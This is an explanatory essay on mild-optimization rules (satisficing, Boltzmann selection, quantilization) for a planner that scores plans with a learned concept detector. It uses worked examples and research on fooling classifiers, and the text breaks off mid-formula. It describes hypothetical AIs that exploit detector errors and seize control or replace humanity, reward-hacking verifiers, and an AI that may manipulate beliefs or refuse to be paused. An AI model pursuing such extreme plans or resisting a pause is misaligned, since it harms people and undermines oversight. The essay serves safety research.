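# Satisficing, Boltzmann selection and quantilization for a planner that scores its plans with a learned concept detector

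## Why would a planner guided by a concept detector choose extreme plans?

Satisficing, Boltzmann selection and quantilization are rules for choosing among scored options without simply taking the highest-scoring one. A satisficer accepts any option above a threshold, Boltzmann selection makes higher-scoring options more likely, and a quantilizer draws at random from the top fraction of some starting distribution. AI safety researchers study these rules because a score usually stands in for something people want but cannot measure directly. A powerful search for the highest score may find an option that scores very well but that nobody wanted.

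Here the options are plans, and a concept detector scores them. The detector is a learned function that outputs a number for how strongly a plan matches a concept, such as "human flourishing". This setting comes from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that would learn and reason by the same broad principles as the human brain.

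### The architecture and the plan

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, produces little of use at birth. Over a lifetime it builds a model of the world, generates plans and predicts how they will turn out. The steering subsystem, centered on the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists mostly of drives and reflexes fixed by evolution, and it supplies the rewards that train the learning subsystem.

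This division raises the question of how fixed drives could respond to learned ideas. An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of an admired scientist, even though the brainstem has no representation of a scientist. Byrnes's answer is a set of learned circuits he calls "thought assessors". Each one takes input from many neurons in the learning subsystem and is trained to predict one signal of the steering subsystem, such as the one for crying or goosebumps. Connections that improve the prediction survive and the others fade, so the circuit comes to respond to concepts that evolution could not have specified in advance. A concept detector is a thought assessor for a concept that programmers have picked.

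In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, Byrnes uses "valence" for the one of these assessments that determines whether the brain keeps a thought. When valence is positive, the thought persists, and any action it contains tends to happen. When valence is very negative, the brain drops the thought and finds another, partly at random. Valence attaches to thoughts rather than actions, so "I will keep my New Year's resolution" and "I will go to the loud, smelly gym" may have opposite valence even when they describe the same trip. Likewise, a planner's score attaches to a plan as the planner represents it, so the same behavior could score differently under another description.

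The theory is unsettled as neuroscience. The essay in Asterisk finds support for it but calls its details far from validated. In *new version of intro to brain like agi safety*, Byrnes names evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker among those who would reject his claim that the cortex learns from scratch. But the problem of extreme plans doesn't depend on the whole theory, because it arises for any planner that scores its plans with a learned function.

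Human rewards come from evolved drives, but programmers would have to write the reward function for a brain-like AGI themselves, and they don't know how to write "human flourishing" in code. Byrnes's plan instead uses the AI's own concept of human flourishing, which it will have learned by absorbing a great deal of human language. People could label videos second by second, marking good examples of human flourishing and moments when someone says the words, and use the labels to train a detector. The programmers would then freeze the detector and base the AI's reward on its output, so a plan would appeal to the AI to the extent that it activates the detector.

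The detector might be wrong from the start, picking up "a person saying these words in a video" instead of the intended concept. Byrnes would check for this by studying when the relevant neurons fire and what they connect to. In the July 2024 revision of his series, he was "pretty optimistic" that programmers could get this far. He is slightly less optimistic in the January 2026 revision, where he finds it "pretty plausible".

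His main doubts concern what happens after that step succeeds. In the AI's world model, the concept of human flourishing is a fuzzy bundle of learned associations, and no possible future matches all of them perfectly. A very capable AI that looks for the best available match could therefore choose a strange future. It might take over the world and stop human society from ever changing, because change would make the match worse. Or it might replace humanity with an endless modified game of *The Sims*, the computer game in which players run the lives of simulated people. Byrnes does not think the game matches the concept well, but the AI would still prefer it if it matched better than anything the AI could bring about with real people.

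These failures can occur with the detector intact. Byrnes does not expect the AI to tamper with its own beliefs to see flourishing everywhere, because tampering would itself be a plan, and the current detector would score it poorly. He says he does not know what such an AI would do, and that it might wipe out humanity or bring about a rather good future. By the end of 2025, he was writing in *My AGI safety research* that alignment plans of this type have "severe issues" that may have no solution. His main objection was that a desire planted at one moment fits badly with an AI that keeps learning and meeting new situations. He has also suggested monitors to detect when the AI's concepts are breaking down.

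### Edge instantiation

*Edge instantiation*, a wiki article by Eliezer Yudkowsky last edited in 2016, gives a general reason to expect the best match to be strange rather than an especially good example of flourishing. Edge instantiation is the tendency of the highest-scoring solution to lie at an extreme edge of the space of solutions. When someone writes or trains a scoring function that sounds as if it should rate an intended outcome X highly, the solution that maximizes it may be a very unnatural instance of X, or not X at all.

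Bill Hibbard once suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile, with pictures of smiling people as training material. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful AI with this goal would fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. If the AI has a quantity M of matter and each face uses m of it, it can make M/m faces. The goal doesn't specify the size of a face, so the AI can make more faces by reducing m. It gets the most faces by making each one as small as it can be while still registering as a smile, and such faces are very different from the training pictures.

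Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general point that an optimizer maximizing some aspects of a solution tends to push the unconstrained aspects to extreme values. This is a stronger claim than that "smile" is ambiguous. If ambiguity were the only problem, a solution drawn at random from everything that counts as a smile would sometimes surprise us. Maximizing makes the surprise systematic, because the optimizer moves every free variable in whichever direction raises the score, however far from normal that takes the solution.

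A learned detector has free variables too, and they are harder to list than the size of a face. Suppose that every clip labeled as human flourishing shows real people, and that no clip contrasts them with convincing simulated ones. The labels then don't determine whether being real matters. The detector's response to simulated people will depend on accidents of training, and a planner that can save resources by simulating people has a reason to try. The designers could add clips of simulated people, but they would have to anticipate this case and every other one like it. Yudkowsky illustrates the difficulty with an AI told to fill a cauldron, which floods the workplace because its score rises with the amount of water. When its makers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it builds other machines without exceeding the limit, and those machines flood the workplace.

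Tests on a weak system might not reveal this problem. An AI that can only tell jokes and run errands will produce smiles in the ordinary way, and its designers will see nothing wrong. Only a more capable AI could make molecular faces instead. The argument assumes, as Yudkowsky says, that human values are complicated. If a short formula could capture everything people value, the most extreme solution by that formula would be exactly what they wanted.

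Byrnes argues in the announcement of his revised series that the worry about extreme plans still applies, even though today's chatbots usually take an instruction in its ordinary sense. Language models, he says, get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitating people, and they pick up common sense in the process. The planner he has in mind would get its abilities by searching for whatever scores well. People will want such a planner to find solutions they would not have thought of, and he sees no principled line between a clever way to meet a specification and a loophole in it.

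### Evidence from image classifiers

Image classifiers can provide evidence about learned detectors, because researchers can search directly for the inputs that score highest and then look at them. In the classic experiment, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) tested AlexNet, which sorted photographs into 1,000 classes after training on 1.3 million images, and LeNet, a smaller network that read handwritten digits. They evolved images using a program that changed them at random and kept whichever version got the highest confidence for a class, meaning the probability the network assigned to that class.

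Fewer than 50 generations of evolution produced images that LeNet classed as digits with 99.99% confidence and that looked like static to people. AlexNet was harder to fool when evolution worked on individual pixels. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence across the classes was only 21.59%, although 45 classes reached 99% or more. Nguyen and colleagues then switched to an encoding that computes each pixel's color from its position, which favors symmetry and repetition. Median confidence rose to 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for natural photographs, and the images were still mostly unrecognizable.

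That result came from the selector, not from the encoding. The same encoding had already produced pictures that both humans and AlexNet could recognize when people on a website chose which images would breed.

The evolved images did contain features that set their class apart from the others, but not the rest of the object. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many images repeated one element, and when the researchers removed the extra copies, confidence often fell a little. This is uncomfortably close to the tiny smiles, where more copies also raise the score.

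Nguyen and colleagues suggest an explanation. A classifier learns boundaries between classes, and in a space with many dimensions, the region on one side of a boundary can be far larger than the region the training examples occupy. The classifier can assign higher confidence to points deep inside the larger region, far from any real photograph, than to the photographs themselves.

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the experiment on two networks newer than AlexNet, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16, and fooled both. The transformer was the easiest of the three to fool. Evolution on single pixels reached a median confidence of about 26% in their rerun with AlexNet and 95% with the transformer under the same settings. They also tried a much cruder search, which starts from a black image, changes one color channel of one random pixel, keeps the change if confidence goes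 up, and repeats this 50,000 times. It reached a median confidence of 98.02% for ResNet-50 and 99.61% for the transformer while changing less than 4% of the pixels, so the final images are almost entirely black.

This crude search also resembles Byrnes's picture of thinking, in which a partly random proposal comes up, a learned signal rates it, and the proposal is kept or discarded. People disagree about whether real agents search hard enough for the comparison to hold.

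Attempts to fix detectors with more training have had mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues added a class for fooling images and retrained AlexNet, and the median confidence of newly evolved images dropped from 88.1% to 11.7%. The same method did not help LeNet, even after 15 rounds. When Gupta and colleagues retrained their networks, ResNet-50 became almost immune to the evolution of single pixels (2.60%), but the crude search still reached 99.72% when allowed three times as many steps. They retrained only the last layer of each network, so retraining more layers might work better. Still, as with the cauldron, patching one kind of extreme leaves others that a different search can find.

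CLIP, an OpenAI model, is more similar to the concept detector. It scores how well an image fits a caption, so almost any phrase can serve as the concept. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) found single images that score highly for many quite different captions, though people find them unrecognizable or unrelated to the captions. Images they optimized for a few captions also scored highly for many others with related meanings.

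By contrast, Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, get recognizable pictures in a wide range of subjects and styles by maximizing the score of models that were never meant to generate images. According to *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026), which borrows the method, the program adds up layers at many resolutions, from a coarse 8 by 8 grid upward, instead of adjusting pixels one by one. It also shifts the image and adds noise at random during the search. This steers the result toward natural-looking images. So a learned detector may contain a good deal of knowledge about its concept that a naive search for the maximum never reveals. The result depends on which candidates the search is likely to reach, as well as on the detector.

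These image results apply to plans only by analogy. A plan is a structured thought about the future, not a grid of pixels, and nobody has a trained detector for human flourishing to test. But the image work does show that a detector can be highly accurate on ordinary examples and still give its highest, most confident scores to nonsense.

### Selection rules, base distributions and amplification

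Nguyen and colleagues mention that if a model also estimated how probable an image is, one could discount its confidence in images that rarely occur. This possible remedy has little to do with improving the classifier. The softer rules for choosing plans build on a related idea, which takes three terms to state precisely.

A *selection rule* is the procedure that turns scored plans into a choice. Maximizing is one such rule. The *base distribution* gives the probability with which the planner would propose or choose each plan before taking its score into account. One might get it from a record of what people do in similar situations, for instance. Write b(x) for the base probability of plan x, and p(x) for its probability under a selection rule. The *amplification* of the plan is the ratio of the two:

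A(x) = p(x) / b(x)

An amplification of 1 means that the rule leaves the plan's probability unchanged, and an amplification of 50 means that the rule makes the plan fifty times as likely. Let V(x) be the plan's *true value*, which is how good it would be by the standard the designers had in mind. The planner has access only to the score, not to V(x). The expected true value of a rule is the sum of b(x) · A(x) · V(x) over all plans, so a very bad plan lowers this sum in proportion to how likely it was to begin with, how much the rule amplifies it, and how bad it is.

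An invented example with 10,000 plans shows how these quantities interact.

| Kind of plan | Number of plans | Total base probability | Score of each | True value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Good | 100 | 0.0999 | 5 | 5 |
| Extreme | 9,000 | 0.0001 | 20 | −1000 |

The detector was trained on ordinary and good plans, and it scores them exactly right. *Extreme plans* are unlike anything in its training, and it gives them very high scores even though they are terrible. They make up nine tenths of the list but only one ten-thousandth of the base probability. These proportions represent the idea that there are many bizarre things people could do but hardly ever do.

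A planner that ignores the scores and draws from the base distribution gets, on average,

0.9 × 1 + 0.0999 × 5 + 0.0001 × (−1000) = 1.2995,

or about 1.3. The extreme plans cost it 0.1 of that average. A maximizer looks for the highest score, finds 20, and picks an extreme plan every time, so its true value is −1000. If it breaks ties at random among the 9,000 extreme plans, it has amplified each of them by a factor of 10,000, and the cost has grown by the same factor, from 0.1 to 1000. The detector's errors are identical in the two cases.

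In the example, a planner that always chose a good plan would get 5, nearly four times the base average, so there is a reason to use the scores. A rule that chose only good and extreme plans would still beat the base distribution if extreme plans made up less than about 0.37% of its choices, which is about 37 times their share in the base distribution.

These numbers are guesses. Nobody knows how common extreme plans would be among the thoughts of a brain-like AGI, how bad they would be, or how much higher they would score than other plans. The results are sensitive to these guesses. For example, if extreme plans had a base probability of 0.01, with the probability of good plans reduced to compensate, the base distribution itself would average −8.65.

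## What does a "good enough" threshold rule out?

In the example with 10,000 plans, a threshold of 5 accepts the 100 good plans and the 9,000 extreme ones, and rejects the rest. Which plan gets chosen then depends on how the planner picks among the 9,100 that pass. People who write about satisficing have had quite different ways of picking in mind.

### Simon's stopping rule

The idea comes from the economist Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he objected that there was no evidence that people in complex situations rank every option and take the best one, as traditional economic theory assumed. His alternative requires only an "aspiration level", which separates satisfactory results from unsatisfactory ones. Someone selling a house might treat $15,000 as the lowest acceptable price. The seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but if offers arrive one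 at a time and the seller must accept or refuse each one before seeing the next, the seller can take the first offer that reaches the level. Using a threshold can also save a great deal of work. In two chess positions that Simon tried, looking for a clearly winning line instead of the best move cut roughly 10²⁴ possible variations to fewer than 100.

In *Rationality within Reason*, the philosopher David Schmidtz (1992) also treats satisficing as a rule for ending a search. A diner who takes the first adequate meal in a cafeteria line is satisficing, but one who stops because the likely gain from looking further isn't worth the effort is still optimizing, and has to estimate that gain. Schmidtz adds that a satisficer need not be moderate, since someone might count a million dollars by age thirty as "enough".

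Both writers wanted to save effort and information. A higher offer for the house really is better, so a seller who stops early loses only some money. With a concept detector, a terrible plan may get a higher score, so the threshold has to serve a purpose Simon never designed it for.

Simon suggested that people raise their aspirations when satisfactory options are easy to find, and lower them when the search is hard. In the example, a planner that raised its threshold even slightly above 5 would have only extreme plans left to accept. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), which models repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs, finds that exploration never settles when the threshold is too high. The planner in the example would settle eventually, but on an extreme plan. If it drew its proposals from the base distribution, this would take 10,000 draws on average,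 so a rule that lowers the threshold after repeated failures might let it accept a less extreme plan first.

### Four designs that share the name

One design keeps the maximizer and caps its utility, usually at 1. In Yudkowsky's cauldron example, the AI gets 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise, so extra water adds no utility. The AI still floods the workplace, because it can raise the probability of a full cauldron from 99.9% to 99.99% by building helpers that keep refilling it in case one of them breaks down or somebody removes water. Arbital's *Mild optimization* makes the same argument about an AI that must paint one car pink, and adds that the AI will use all the energy it can reach if one more unit can always raise expected utility slightly.

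The same thing happens with a capped detector score. Suppose the planner counts any score above 5 as 5, and a failed plan as 0. A good plan works 99.9% of the time, while an extreme plan works 99.99% of the time, perhaps because it removes everyone who might interfere. Their expected capped scores are 4.995 and 4.9995, so the maximizer takes the extreme plan, since the score includes no penalty to offset the tiny gain.

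This argument assumes a planner that weighs possible outcomes by their probabilities. Byrnes's detector rates the plan as the planner imagines it, and programmers could cap that rating directly. Every plan at the cap would then tie, so the planner would have no probability to keep raising, but it would still need some way to choose among the tied plans.

A second design accepts any plan whose *expected* score reaches the threshold. An AI that needs only a 95% chance of a pink car may paint one and stop. But a plan with a 99.999999% chance also passes, even if it uses up a galaxy. Yudkowsky worries that a single maximizing step anywhere in the AI's thinking could then determine which passing plan it chooses. For example, the routine that suggests plans might minimize its own disk space, and this might lead it to suggest a plan that floods the room. A plan to build a maximizer to do the job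 may also pass.

In a March 2015 LessWrong post, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued more generally that the main problem with a satisficer is that its behavior is undefined. He imagines an AI that needs an expected utility of 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. It could just press the button, but it could also turn the universe into cream cheese first, or write an enormous piece of Harry Potter fan fiction and persuade people on Reddit to invent ways of pressing the button. Its goal gives it no reason either to take these extra steps or to avoid them. If the designers want it to do the minimum necessary, they have to define "minimum" and build that in.

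An expected-score threshold gives every rejected plan a probability of zero but does not limit how probability is divided among the accepted plans. Each extreme plan in the example has a base probability of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, so a satisficer that settled on one of them would amplify it 90 million times while still meeting the threshold.

The two remaining designs fill this gap. One takes the first acceptable plan that the search finds, which is how Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines a satisficer. The other samples at random among all the acceptable plans. Neither is complete until the designers specify an order or a set of probabilities, and the results differ enormously:

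| How the planner picks among plans scoring at least 5 | Chance of an extreme plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Samples in proportion to base probability | 0.1% | 3.995 |
| Draws proposals from the base distribution and takes the first acceptable one | 0.1% | 3.995 |
| Samples uniformly | 98.9% | about −989 |
| Searches from the highest score down and takes the first acceptable plan | 100% | −1000 |

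The top two rows agree because they describe the same rule. Acceptable plans have a total base probability of 0.1, so the search ends after ten proposals on average. The chance that it ends on an extreme plan is 0.0001/0.1, or 0.1%. Every acceptable plan becomes ten times as likely as before, which raises the expected harm from extreme plans from 0.1 to 1. Uniform sampling ignores how unusual a plan is, and 9,000 of the 9,100 acceptable plans are extreme, so it chooses an extreme plan about 99% of the time. Each good plan becomes about one-ninth as likely as in the base distribution.

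So a planner with this threshold can do about three times as well as the base distribution, or nearly as badly as a maximizer. Simon saw the same gap in his own theory. He wrote that when a chess player has several moves that force a win, no theory predicts which one the player will examine first. This hardly matters in chess, because all of those moves win.

In its report, Google DeepMind expects such rules to reduce performance too much to be justified as a safety measure, because they restrict all of an agent's planning. The example doesn't show this loss because none of its good plans scores above 5. If some excellent plans scored 10, a planner that stopped at 5 would usually miss them.

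### Thresholds on several detectors

Byrnes has suggested using thresholds with many detectors instead of one. Some would track safety, such as whether the AI is being helpful or doing something an ethical human might plausibly do. Another might track the task, such as reducing global warming. He thinks simply adding up their outputs is probably a bad idea, because a plan could do terribly on every safety detector but one and make up for it with an extremely high score on that one. He would apply strongly diminishing returns, acceptability thresholds, or both before adding the outputs, but he has no firm view on the details.

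Simon had proposed something similar for choices with several incomparable aspects, such as a job's salary, climate and prestige. An option is satisfactory only if it meets a separate threshold for each aspect. Unlike a threshold on a single total, this prevents a huge success in one aspect from offsetting a disaster in another.

This gives less protection if the same plans fool all of the detectors. Suppose the planner in the example gets three more detectors. Each accepts all of the good plans and one extreme plan in ten, and their mistakes are independent. About nine extreme plans then pass every test, and uniform sampling picks one of them about 8% of the time instead of 98.9%. But in Byrnes's version the planner still adds up the outputs and looks for a high total, so the original detector's score of 20 could lead it to one of the nine.

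The mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, either. The detectors would share a world model and perhaps their training videos, and concepts such as "helpful" and "ethical" are closely related. A plan that fools one detector may well fool detectors for related concepts, as with the images that fooled CLIP.

### Adding an upper limit

All of these designs accept a plan however far its score exceeds the threshold. Jobst Heitzig, who leads a project at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), wants AI agents to have upper limits as well. PIK's *The SatisfIA project* calls a goal with such limits an "aspiration". For example, a climate-managing AI might have to keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP, and an AI that must add between four and five buckets of water has failed if it floods the room. The project distinguishes this from satisficing because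 a satisficer still treats more of some quantity as better.

*Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* gives the simplest version, in which the agent must make the expected total of some quantity *equal* to a target. The agent has a model of the world, and works backward from the end of the task to find the smallest and largest expected totals it could reach from each situation. It can hit any target in between by choosing at random, with the right probabilities, between the policy that maximizes the total and the one that minimizes it. But an AI that restored the average temperature like this might cause either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect. The algorithm therefore looks for actions in between:

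1. For each action, find the total within that action's reachable range that is closest to the target.
2. Pick one action whose total is at or below the target, and one whose total is at or above it.
3. Choose between them with probabilities that make the average equal to the target.
4. After seeing the result, set a new target at the same relative position within the range that is now reachable.

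For example, suppose a household robot has to bring home 2.5 apples on average. The market sells packs of three, and the robot can buy one or two. If it walks, it is sure to arrive, so its reachable range is 3 to 6 apples. If it takes public transport, it arrives two times in three, so the range is 2 to 4. If it stays home, it gets nothing. When the robot's two options are staying home and walking, it walks with probability 5/6 and buys one pack, which gives 2.5 apples on average. If it considers public transport instead, it always chooses that option, because 2.5 is within the range for public transport. Since 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, the robot's new target if it reaches the market is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75. It reaches the market two thirds of the time, so the average is again 2.5.

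The method provably meets its target whenever the target is reachable and the world model predicts correctly. It also addresses the problem of an agent trying to make success ever more certain. The agent can aim for a 99% chance of success, and a plan with a 99.99% chance would then miss that target.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and colleagues, 2024) extends the guarantee to several quantities at once. The goal becomes a region of acceptable combinations, such as ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each. At each step, the agent picks one action freely, gives it as much probability as it can, and mixes in other actions to keep the average inside the region. Preparing for a task takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions in the world model.

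The agent can use safety criteria when choosing among adequate actions. It might prefer actions close to those of a default policy learned from people, or avoid situations from which it could throw the world into disorder. Dima and colleagues advise against fully optimizing any such criterion, and would use the criteria only to make some actions more likely than others. They also argue that choosing at random among adequate actions is itself a safety measure, because a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. That holds only if harmful actions are rare among the adequate ones. In the example, they are so common that uniform sampling is nearly always disastrous.

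A requirement on the expected score can also allow extreme plans. A planner that must achieve an expected score of 5 could choose an ordinary plan with probability 15/19 and an extreme one with probability 4/19. This would average exactly 5 but carry a 21% chance of catastrophe. Designers could limit the variance of the score, or apply the limits to each plan's score instead of the average.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) instead construct a measure of people's long-term power, based on how many of a wide range of possible goals each person could attain. Their AI "softly" maximizes this measure, so it is more likely, but not certain, to choose better actions. An earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), includes an experiment in a simple grid world and concludes that such systems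 might be safer than reward maximizers. It also lists possible side effects, including manipulating people's beliefs and sometimes refusing to be paused. So we still need to ask what a strong optimizer would do with the new measure.

### Would an extreme plan score above the limit?

In the example, an upper limit rules out every extreme plan. If the planner accepts only plans that score between 4 and 6, it gets a true value of 5. But this depends on the example giving all extreme plans a score of 20.

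Some evidence suggests that the worst errors lie near the top of the score range. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) studies robot controllers that propose several short sequences of actions and carry out the one that a learned verifier scores highest. As the number of proposals rises from 5 to 50, the verifier's score for the chosen sequence rises, but the sequence's score in an accurate simulator falls. An upper limit on the verifier's score might have helped.

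The results from image classifiers are less encouraging. The patterned images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved had about the same median confidence as natural photographs, so a limit low enough to reject most of them would probably have rejected most photographs too. The results of the crude search by Gupta and colleagues are worse still. It started from a black image and climbed to 99% confidence, and the images it normally passed through at lower confidence were even closer to solid black. A search stopped between 60% and 80% would have returned one of those.

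An upper limit removes the pressure toward extremes, because an AI that must produce exactly 1,000 smiles gains nothing by shrinking them to fit in more. But 1,000 molecular smiles still satisfy the goal, and they may be the easiest way to do it. Limits make most sense for quantities that the agent can measure correctly and that people can have too much of, such as apples or degrees of warming. They help less when the measure is wrong, because a moderate reading can then be as wrong as a high one.

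It is also unclear where the limits should go. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), on training image generators, points out that different prompts have different highest achievable rewards. Pushing every image toward one fixed upper value can therefore encourage shortcuts on prompts where no legitimate image can reach it. A planner with one score range for all its tasks would have the same problem. Heitzig's algorithm first checks that a target is reachable, but if the quantity is a detector's score, an extreme plan can make an unreachable target look reachable.

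*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) derives a limit on a different quantity from the assumption that the gap between score and true value can't exceed some amount ε(d), where d is how far the agent's behavior has moved from a baseline. Behavior with a score of at least t then has a true value of at least t − ε(d). ε(d) doesn't depend on the score. Someone would still have to estimate ε for a real detector, and it might be too large to be useful. In the example, an extreme plan's score exceeds its true value by 1,020. If the same plan scored 5, inside the limits, the gap would still be 1,005.

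## Does choosing plans by Boltzmann selection keep extreme plans rare?

Boltzmann selection has no threshold. The planner can choose any plan, but a higher score makes a plan more likely, and a number β sets how much the score counts. In the simplest version, the probability of plan x is

p(x) = exp(β · s(x)) / Z

where s(x) is the plan's score, and Z is the sum of exp(β · s) over all plans, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 0 every plan is equally likely, and as β grows the rule approaches maximizing. The other version also weights each plan by its base probability:

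p(x) = b(x) · exp(β · s(x)) / Z

Here Z includes the base weights too, and β = 0 gives back the base distribution.

The simple version is the weighted version with a base distribution that gives every plan the same probability. In the example with 10,000 plans, 9,000 are extreme, so the simple version picks an extreme plan 90% of the time even at β = 0, when the detector has no influence. At β = 0.1 it picks one 98% of the time. Only the weighted version could keep extreme plans rare.

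### Noisy choice in people and animals

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to its strength. If strength is the exponential of value, Luce's rule becomes Boltzmann selection, also called softmax. According to *Integrating probabilistic models of perception and interactive neural networks*, Hinton and Sejnowski brought its "temperature", 1/β, into neural network research from statistical physics. As the temperature falls, selection shifts from random guessing to maximizing.

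Psychologists and neuroscientists now routinely fit the rule to behavior. *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents* uses it to model people's choices between two stimuli. In *Altered Risk-Based Decision Making following Adolescent Alcohol Use*, it predicted the choices of 11 of 12 rats better than chance. The source of the randomness is less clear. *Models of Dynamic Belief Updating in Psychosis* lists exploration, imprecise learning and fitting the wrong model as possible causes.

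Where noisy choice in brains is useful, it helps an animal explore. The animal tries the option that looks worse, sees what happens and corrects its estimate. Nobody proposed this as a safety measure, and a planner that tries an extreme plan may not get the chance to correct its estimate. These experiments also tend to offer only two options, so we can learn little from them about how Boltzmann selection performs when there are thousands of bad plans.

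### A penalty for moving away from the base distribution

The weighted version has a second justification, which has nothing to do with noise. It is the best possible rule for a planner that wants a high expected score but pays a penalty for departing from the base distribution. The penalty is 1/β times the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence:

KL(p‖b) = sum of p(x) · log(p(x)/b(x)) over all plans

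The ratio inside the logarithm is the amplification A(x), so the divergence is the average log amplification of the plans the planner picks. It is zero if the planner samples from the base distribution unchanged. It also measures how easily an observer could distinguish the planner's choices from samples of the base distribution. With a divergence of 0.01, an observer would need about 230 choices, on average, to gather ten-to-one evidence that the planner wasn't sampling from the base distribution.

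Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, include a short proof that the penalty leads to Boltzmann selection:

1. The planner wants to maximize the sum of p(x) · s(x), minus (1/β) · KL(p‖b).
2. Since s(x) = (1/β) · log exp(β · s(x)), both terms fit into one sum: (1/β) times the sum of p(x) · log[b(x) · exp(β · s(x)) / p(x)].
3. Let p\*(x) be the Boltzmann probability, so that b(x) · exp(β · s(x)) = Z · p\*(x). The sum then becomes (1/β) · log Z − (1/β) · KL(p‖p\*).
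4. The planner can't change Z, and a KL divergence is never negative. The best choice is therefore the one that makes the last term zero, p = p\*.

This is also the objective behind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to tune chatbots. A learned reward model scores the chatbot's answers, and a KL penalty keeps the chatbot close to the model it started from. (Papers on RLHF often write β for the weight of the penalty, which is 1/β here.) Results about RLHF with a KL penalty therefore largely apply to Boltzmann selection, though real training only approximates the formula.

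The penalty doesn't depend on how good or bad a plan is, and its logarithm keeps it small for rare plans even when their probability rises a lot. Making a plan a thousand times as likely contributes only 6.9 times the plan's new probability to the penalty, which is little if that probability is still small.

### How amplification grows with the score

Dividing the Boltzmann probability by b(x) gives the amplification:

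A(x) = exp(β · s(x)) / Z

Amplification therefore grows exponentially with the score. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, states the same fact for pairs of outputs. The odds of one output against another are their base odds times the exponential of the scaled difference in their scores. If the scores are wrong, the exponential magnifies the error. In the example, an extreme plan scores 15 points more than a good one, so β = 0.5 amplifies it about 1,800 times as much as the good one.

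| β | Chance of a good plan | Chance of an extreme plan | Average true value | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 0.01% | 1.30 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 14.2% | 0.06% | 0.93 | 0.0095 |
| 0.5 | 24.8% | 44.9% | −448 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03% | 99.96% | −999.6 | 9.2 |

At β = 0.1, extreme plans are still rare, with a probability of 0.0006, and the planner's behavior is almost indistinguishable from the base distribution. But the average is already worse than if the planner had ignored the detector. No positive β does better than β = 0 in this example, because the loss from extreme plans is always larger than the gain from choosing good plans more often.

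The result depends heavily on how much the detector overrates extreme plans. If it gave them 6 instead of 20, Boltzmann selection with β = 0.5 would choose one only 0.07% of the time, and the average would rise to 2.06. Extreme plans stay rare in that case because they score only slightly higher than the good ones, which is too little to offset their low base probability. Designers who knew that the detector's errors were this small could use the rule with some confidence, but they would still have to keep β modest, since β = 5 would raise the chance of an extreme plan to 13%.

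Dandapanthula and colleagues give a formula for the point at which rare errors take over. In their model, the base distribution produces bad outputs with a total probability of ε, and the scoring function rates each of them γ points above the good output. Bad outputs make up at least half of all choices once

β ≥ log((1 − ε)/ε) / γ

In this formula, the β at which bad outputs take over grows only with the logarithm of their rarity. If their base probability is one in ten thousand, they take over at β = 9.2/γ. Making them a hundred times rarer raises this threshold only to 13.8/γ, whereas doubling γ halves it.

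In practice a planner could not compute Z by listing every plan, and estimating it from samples is hard because most of the sum may come from plans that are very rarely sampled, which is also why the rule is dangerous. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that if scores follow a standard normal distribution and β is 10, a reasonable estimate takes about 10⁴⁰ samples. They avoid the problem by exponentiating each output's rank instead of its score.

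A planner might instead draw n proposals from the base distribution and apply the formula only to those. This would be safer than the exact rule. A plan can't be chosen unless it is among the proposals, so its amplification can't exceed n. With ten proposals, the chance of an extreme plan in the example stays at or below 0.1% for any β. But this protection comes from the small number of proposals, and a planner with a more powerful search would lose it.

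### Heavy-tailed errors

In the example, the detector overrates extreme plans by a fixed amount. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask what happens if a score can be wrong by any amount. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the score as true value plus an error, and their answer depends on the error's *tail*, which is how quickly errors become rare as they get larger.

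A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. The distribution of wealth is heavy-tailed, unlike the normal distribution. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores under the base distribution are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, you can find another distribution whose average score is as high as you like and whose KL divergence from the base is as small as you like.

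The proof constructs such a distribution. Pick a very high score t and a constant c, and raise the probability of scoring above t to c/t, without changing the relative probabilities of plans on either side of t. The rare plans now add at least c to the average score, because they come up c/t of the time and score more than t. The divergence is roughly

(c/t) · log[(c/t) / P(score > t)]

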